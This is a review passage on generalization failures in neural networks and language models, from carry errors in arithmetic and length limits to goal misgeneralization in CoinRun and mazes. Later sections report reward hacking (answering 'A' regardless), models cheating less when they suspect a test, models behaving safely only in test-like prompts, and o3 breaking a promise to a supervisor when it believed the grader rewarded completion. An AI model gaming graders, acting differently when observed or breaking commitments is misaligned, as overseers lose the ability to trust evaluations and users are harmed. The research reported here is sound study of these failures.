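If a model stores different properties of an answer separately, it might get some right and others wrong. Bolton and colleagues found signs of this when they gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems with numbers of one to four digits. The signs were strongest in Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the highest columns,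 most of its wrong digits were off by one instead.

The pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. The experiment didn't examine the internals of any model, so separate storage of odd and even is a plausible but not directly tested explanation.

A similar account of addition suggests why long carries would be difficult. Wen and colleagues (2026), whose work Bolton and colleagues build on, propose that a model estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. The quantity is

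Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the two digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds column of 445 + 555, Φ = 0.9 + 0.10 = 1, so there is a carry. For 444 + 555, Φ = 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so there is none. A small amount of noise could tip either estimate over the boundary.

Each additional column that sums to 9 divides the smallest difference between "carry" and "no carry" by ten. With one such column the difference is 0.01, and with four it is 0.00001. In a model that worked this way, noise in the estimate would therefore limit how long a carry chain the model could handle in practice. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit addition cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. Bolton and colleagues found no such clustering in multiplication, where the model has to compute and add several partial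 products.

Writing out the steps can help because a model that writes down each carry must choose a single value for it. As long as it writes the right token, small errors in its internal numbers disappear. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that this is why models are perfect on short tasks. The networks described earlier remove small errors in the same way, by snapping to one of a fixed set of states after every step. But if the model writes a wrong token, it then reads that token back as if it were correct.

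### A miscount predicted from attention heads

The best example of predicting a language model's errors from its internals comes from a study of counting. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly deployed model from Anthropic, places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives text as tokens of varying length, with no information about how many characters each contains. To place a line break correctly, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

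Several attention heads share the counting. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over more recent ones, so its attention pattern gives a rough measure of how many tokens have passed. The heads convert this into characters using an average of about four per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. Their outputs add up to a position on a curve inside the model, and other heads compare that position with the line width. When the researchers replaced the model's internal values for one count with those for another, this changed whether it broke the line.

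They then looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a new count might sensibly begin, and some of the heads attended to them instead of the last line break. The researchers predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, so they inserted it into a passage without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break, to which it had given a probability of 79%.

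As a check, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly symbols used in code, and the counting heads also attended to many of them. The trick also worked when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

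Inserting "@@" creates a distinguishing input, because correct counting and the model's method give different answers. The researchers found it by studying attention heads, whereas a tester who tried random passages of prose would be unlikely to include those characters. However, they first needed a detailed account of the mechanism, and the failure is unrelated to input size. They studied lines of up to 150 characters. The model's internal signals for the count become less precise as the count grows, so its accuracy on much longer lines would be worth testing.

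### Limits that survive pretraining

Language models first train on enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, so they might learn general skills that small networks trained on a single task do not. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this with copying and with finding a symbol next to a given one. C-RASP, the counting language described earlier, predicts which versions should extend to longer inputs. Copying should extend if no symbol repeats, and finding a neighbour should extend if the query symbol occurs only once or the model has to use its first occurrence. Copying with repeated symbols should not extend, and neither should finding the neighbour of the query symbol's last occurrence. The direction of copying or searching shouldn't matter.

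Direction did matter for pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They were consistently better at finding the symbol to the right of a given one than the symbol to its left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. They were also almost perfect at copying strings of up to 50 symbols with repeats but poor at finding a neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, even though C-RASP predicts that the second task should extend to every length and the first should not.

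The practical consequences appeared in a task with lists of software changes, where Llama models could list the changes almost perfectly in their original order but did worse in reverse order.

Researchers also asked the models to copy longer passages, paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random pseudo-Latin, where meaning gives no help. As predicted, errors began almost exclusively after tokens that occurred more than once with different continuations. The program that researchers extracted from a small copying network has the same weakness. A 100-digit number contains many such repeats, which may also be why a model can miscopy a sum it has correctly computed with code.

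Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task separately, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. The difference between directions largely disappeared. On inputs of 101 to 200 tokens, the model was perfect on every task that has a C-RASP program and made errors on every task that does not. Pretraining had therefore changed which abilities were easy to use but had not removed the limits on length. This result comes from one fairly small model, though. Larger models train on much longer texts, so any similar limit may lie beyond the lengths that most users need.

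### Do the written steps themselves generalize?

Writing out steps turns one hard computation into many easy ones, but the model still has to find the right information at each step. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects length generalization. In the paper's task, a list of statements links variables in a chain, and each statement gives an action that turns one variable's value into that of the next. The network writes the values one at a time, and at each step it must find the value it just wrote and the statement that applies next.

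They compared two kinds of action. One is like turning a dial with six positions, where exactly one turn takes the dial from any given position to any other. The other is like following one object as five objects are shuffled, where 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move an object from any given place to any other.

The researchers prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns both tasks with written steps. On dial-like tasks, training on short problems is enough to solve problems of length up to d^c, where d is the maximum length in their setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. On shuffles, the network reaches only a fixed multiple of the training length. This is because the network trained on the dial focuses sharply on the two items it needs, while the network trained on shuffles still gives some attention to other items, and that attention adds up as the list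 grows.

Self-training can extend the length of problems a network can solve. The network solves problems twice as long as those it has trained on, trains on its own written solutions, and then doubles the length again. This works because the network is already accurate at the doubled length when it writes the solutions. Starting from length 8, seven doublings would reach 1,024. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that this can continue up to length d, and in their experiments, after several rounds, the network did as well on the shuffling task as on the dial task.

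In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied what happens with no maximum length. Earlier theorems had shown that a transformer with enough written steps can carry out any computation, but not that it can learn to do so from short examples. Kraus and colleagues prove that if the working uses a fixed set of symbols and a C-RASP program can produce every step, the task must belong to TC⁰. Tracking five shuffled objects and evaluating nested logical formulas are probably outside this class. For such tasks, the idealized learner from the earlier theory cannot guarantee correct working at every length. This doesn't contradict the self-training result, which only covers lengths up to d and uses problems where each statement names its variables.

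For some tasks, suitable intermediate steps exist even with a fixed set of symbols. To find whether 1101 has an even or odd number of 1s, for example, a model can write "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. Each step depends only on counts, so a C-RASP program can produce it.

General computation is harder because a model has to look up the latest value of something that may have changed many times, and C-RASP cannot reliably find the last occurrence of a symbol. To get around this, Kraus and colleagues change the written steps so that every storage location has its own label, called a signpost, and each change is recorded as a pair of old and new values.

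Suppose a location starts at 0 and the working records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The current value must be 1, because there are two changes to 1 and only one away from it. The model can work this out by counting, without identifying which change came last. Under the same idealized assumptions, Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer using both devices can learn to carry out any computation at any length. The working grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the computation.

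The guarantee requires a supply of signposts that grows with the problem. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so it will eventually run out of single tokens to use as signposts. The method may still help at practical sizes. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch did not extend ordinary written working to longer problems on parity, logical formulas or shuffles, but adding signposts and records of changes improved their results. The same ideas helped existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. For instance, the models were better at finding the final value of a variable in a piece of code when comments in the code recorded how its value changed.

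## What does this teach about goal misgeneralization?

A sum or a sorted list has one right answer, so a training algorithm can compare the network's output with it directly. Many AI systems also learn through reinforcement learning, in which the system, called an agent, takes a series of actions and training strengthens the behaviour that earned reward. Just as a shortcut and the correct method can give the same answers on short sums, two goals can earn identical reward in every training situation and still require different actions elsewhere.

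*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure under conditions that differ from training, in which the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to be optimizing something else. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. The paper's formal test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation is intractable for large environments.

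Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system. They also require that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting with at most a little further training or prompting. Under both definitions, the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates this problem from goal misspecification, where the training objective is wrong, and notes that a system can have both problems.

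### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

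An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, so the success rate needs a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that a larger share reduced it further. They also tested whether the original agents had learned to move right or to go to the end wall. Both goals predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so they built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it reached one, which fits a goal of moving right. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different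 substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

Shah and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles a failure of length generalization. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroy monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. As with long carries, a situation that was rare at the training length became common beyond it. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

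### Rare levels and regret

A small share of varied levels was enough for CoinRun, but other environments could need a larger share. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied when these varied levels have little effect on training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy (the wrong goal) is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, so training on it never discourages the proxy. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short on the true goal.

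Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99, and one that looks for the cheese averages 1. Ordinary training is meant to maximize average reward but rarely reaches the maximum exactly. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the maximum, it can produce the mouse that always runs to the corner.

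If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of levels are distinguishing, always pursuing the proxy lowers the average reward by at most α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the shortfall allowed in training is α or more, the trained policy can be one that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such a policy.

Their remedy replaces average reward with regret:

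regret = best achievable reward in a level − reward the agent earns there.

An adversary chooses the training levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to make it small. The corner-running mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when it is out of the way. The adversary would therefore choose only levels of the second kind, which raises the average cost of ignoring the cheese from 0.01 to 1. (An adversary that simply looked for low rewards might fill the training with mazes that no mouse can solve.)

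The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If an agent's worst-case regret is at most ε, its average regret is also at most ε on any mix of the available levels, including the mix it meets after deployment.

The researchers tested this on three maze tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table shows roughly what share ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

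| True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, usually in a corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Open chests, which takes keys | Collect keys | 10% |

In the corner task, every regret-based method tested succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The best method succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, even one distinguishing level in 100,000. It saved levels with high regret, made small changes to them, and calculated the best achievable reward exactly.

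An exact calculation is seldom possible outside such simple mazes. A more practical version estimated the best achievable reward on each level from the highest score so far on that level. In the task with keys and chests, this did worse than ordinary training because agents seldom earned a high score on a distinguishing level by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. The adversary must also be able to find or create distinguishing levels. When the original data contained none, the method worked only if the adversary's changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

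### The right answer is always A

Language models can also learn the wrong rule from correct rewards. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) gave models multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. A model got the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A, so the training data could not distinguish the two rules, as with the bracket networks.

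With the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. The same model trained on shuffled options got 82% right. Some models failed almost completely, while the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate. The timing and strength of the effect varied between seeds.

Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model judge found this in 66% of answers, but a simple check of the last number in the reasoning found it in only 19%. A model that always chose A would get about 75% of shuffled questions wrong, so it would have solved most of those problems by the judge's figure, but only about a quarter by the other. Either way, the model kept some of its mathematical ability, which fits the definition of goal misgeneralization better than a loss of that ability does.

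Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps with shuffled answer options. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 exam questions from other subjects, so fixing the behaviour on one kind of input did not reliably fix it on others.

### Chance and simplicity

Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. In one experiment, they trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went for the gem, which suggests that they had learned to look for colour rather than shape.

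In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and found a different explanation. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Apparently some had learned to find the goal in the red channel and others in the green one. When the researchers made the background black and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. The agents differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. The choice of channel explained only a little over half of the variation in a related preference.

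A particular way of generalizing can also be rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Someone who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing a type that occurs once in 512.

A simplified model of training helps explain how chance can decide between equally good behaviours. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ. Each weight depends on an underlying score, and training changes that score at the rate

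wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture).

Even though two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight grows faster, so a small initial lead becomes a larger one.

Simplicity doesn't reliably predict what a model learns here, just as it didn't for sorting and finding a minimum. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, and "move right" fits. But "always choose A" is far simpler than solving a maths problem, and the larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems. Perhaps a model that already gets nearly everything right has little to gain from switching to A, but that can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B could also solve most of the problems and still collapsed.

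Finding inputs on which the candidate rules give different outputs is more useful than guessing which rule is simpler. Testing the system on these inputs reveals what it has learned, and adding them to training can change what it learns, much as the choice of training graphs did for connectivity.

### Goals without an answer key

We can check a network's answer to a 10,000-digit sum by computing the right one. The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assumes a reliable reward in every distinguishing level, which is easy to provide in a maze, where it is obvious whether the mouse found the cheese. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. An adversary that searches for high regret might then concentrate training on those errors.

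Many intended goals have no such check. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that designers could write down their preferences given enough time, but remain uncertain of the result until they do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers would have to train on an easier substitute task, and success there shows only how the model behaves on that task.

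Even correct training labels can fail to determine which goal a network learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to answer questions about computer code. The agent might learn to give the correct label, or to give the label that a human engineer would give. If the engineer was right about every training example, both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer. To tell which rule the agent has learned, someone has to know the right answer in a case that the engineer gets wrong.

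*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a partial solution to this problem. Developers would write many imperfect measures of the intended behaviour, train on some, and test on the rest. This could expose a model that had learned the peculiarities of the training measures. It would not expose an error that all the measures share, just as comparing two networks does not reveal a carry limit they have in common.

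### Failing competently

A network that drops a carry outputs a wrong number, and more computing power doesn't make that number more harmful, but an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to pursue that goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional game that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could often follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could see the negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

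Suppose an agent plans with an internal model of how the world works but judges outcomes by the wrong standard. Richard Ngo and colleagues conclude in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that a better model of the world would make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Methods that help an algorithm work on larger inputs could therefore make a goal failure worse.

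The contrast is less sharp in how easy the failure is to notice. A wrong sum looks as plausible as a right one, so a tester has to check it to find the error. An agent that gets stuck is obviously broken to anyone watching, but one that runs smoothly to the end of a level looks as if it is working, even if it is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Tests that a model recognizes

Large language models can often tell whether an input comes from a tester or a user, which a small addition network cannot do. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a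 substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's rates of awareness of being tested as significant and says this awareness is "not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

These percentages don't show whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating this. A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a behaviour benchmark. The same line barely changed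 the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, chosen to show the effect clearly.

A model can behave differently in tests without having any concept of testing. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which harmful and harmless prompts differed in writing style. The models learned to rely on the style instead of a safety principle, so they behaved safely in test situations and unsafely in realistic ones. The 3/m rule for random tests gives no protection in such cases.

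The usual remedy of adding distinguishing inputs to training also works less well when a model suspects it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that works out what its grader wants and does that. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model behaves as intended, so it earns as much reward on each new graded example as a model with the right goal would. Training on longer sums at least eliminates the rules with shorter carry limits.

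To separate the two goals, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed by fine-tuning two copies on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They put the preferences in training documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

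They applied this to unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The method also gave the right answer on short programming tasks for three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They caution that the documents might still favour one side in a way they had not considered.

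### Does the system have a goal at all?

Comparing wrong goals with faulty algorithms assumes that a goal is something a network learns and carries from one situation to another. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a strong version of this claim in 2019, describing learned systems that search for actions that serve an explicitly represented objective. Ngo and colleagues define internally represented goals more broadly, including implicit representations that function similarly. If such goals exist, they should help predict what a system will do in situations unlike any in training, and researchers might be able to find them inside the network.

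Shah and colleagues treat attributing a goal as a way of describing behaviour in a particular setting, so the same system may have different goals in different settings. They do not require the system to have an internal goal. Højmark and colleagues cite Alex Turner's 2022 argument that a model can reliably act in ways that earn reward without representing reward. They look for a representation of the grader, but they treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of input.

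Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that fits this more sceptical view. They first taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training had mostly changed which character the model played, and calling the result a new goal would add little. The researchers built in both characters, so models trained without them may not work this way.

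*Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers changes between training and deployment less worrying than poor substitute tasks, partly because developers can continue training on data from deployment. For the model that Barzdukas and colleagues built, this further training always comes too late. Training it on tasks dated 2025 left it underperforming on tasks dated 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not help with the 2027 ones.

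A tester can check whether a proposed goal predicts a network's behaviour in new cases, whether or not the network contains that goal. Mishra and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had been trained with the right answer always at A, and asked it to choose between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when the two options were swapped. The goal "choose A" predicted both results, while a harmful goal would explain only the first.

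The CoinRun agent's behaviour also fits a simple habit of moving right. The late version of o3 is harder to describe as a habit, because its usual behaviour reversed when its beliefs about its grader changed, even though the task stayed the same. A tester looking for that kind of goal has to vary the model's beliefs as well as its inputs.
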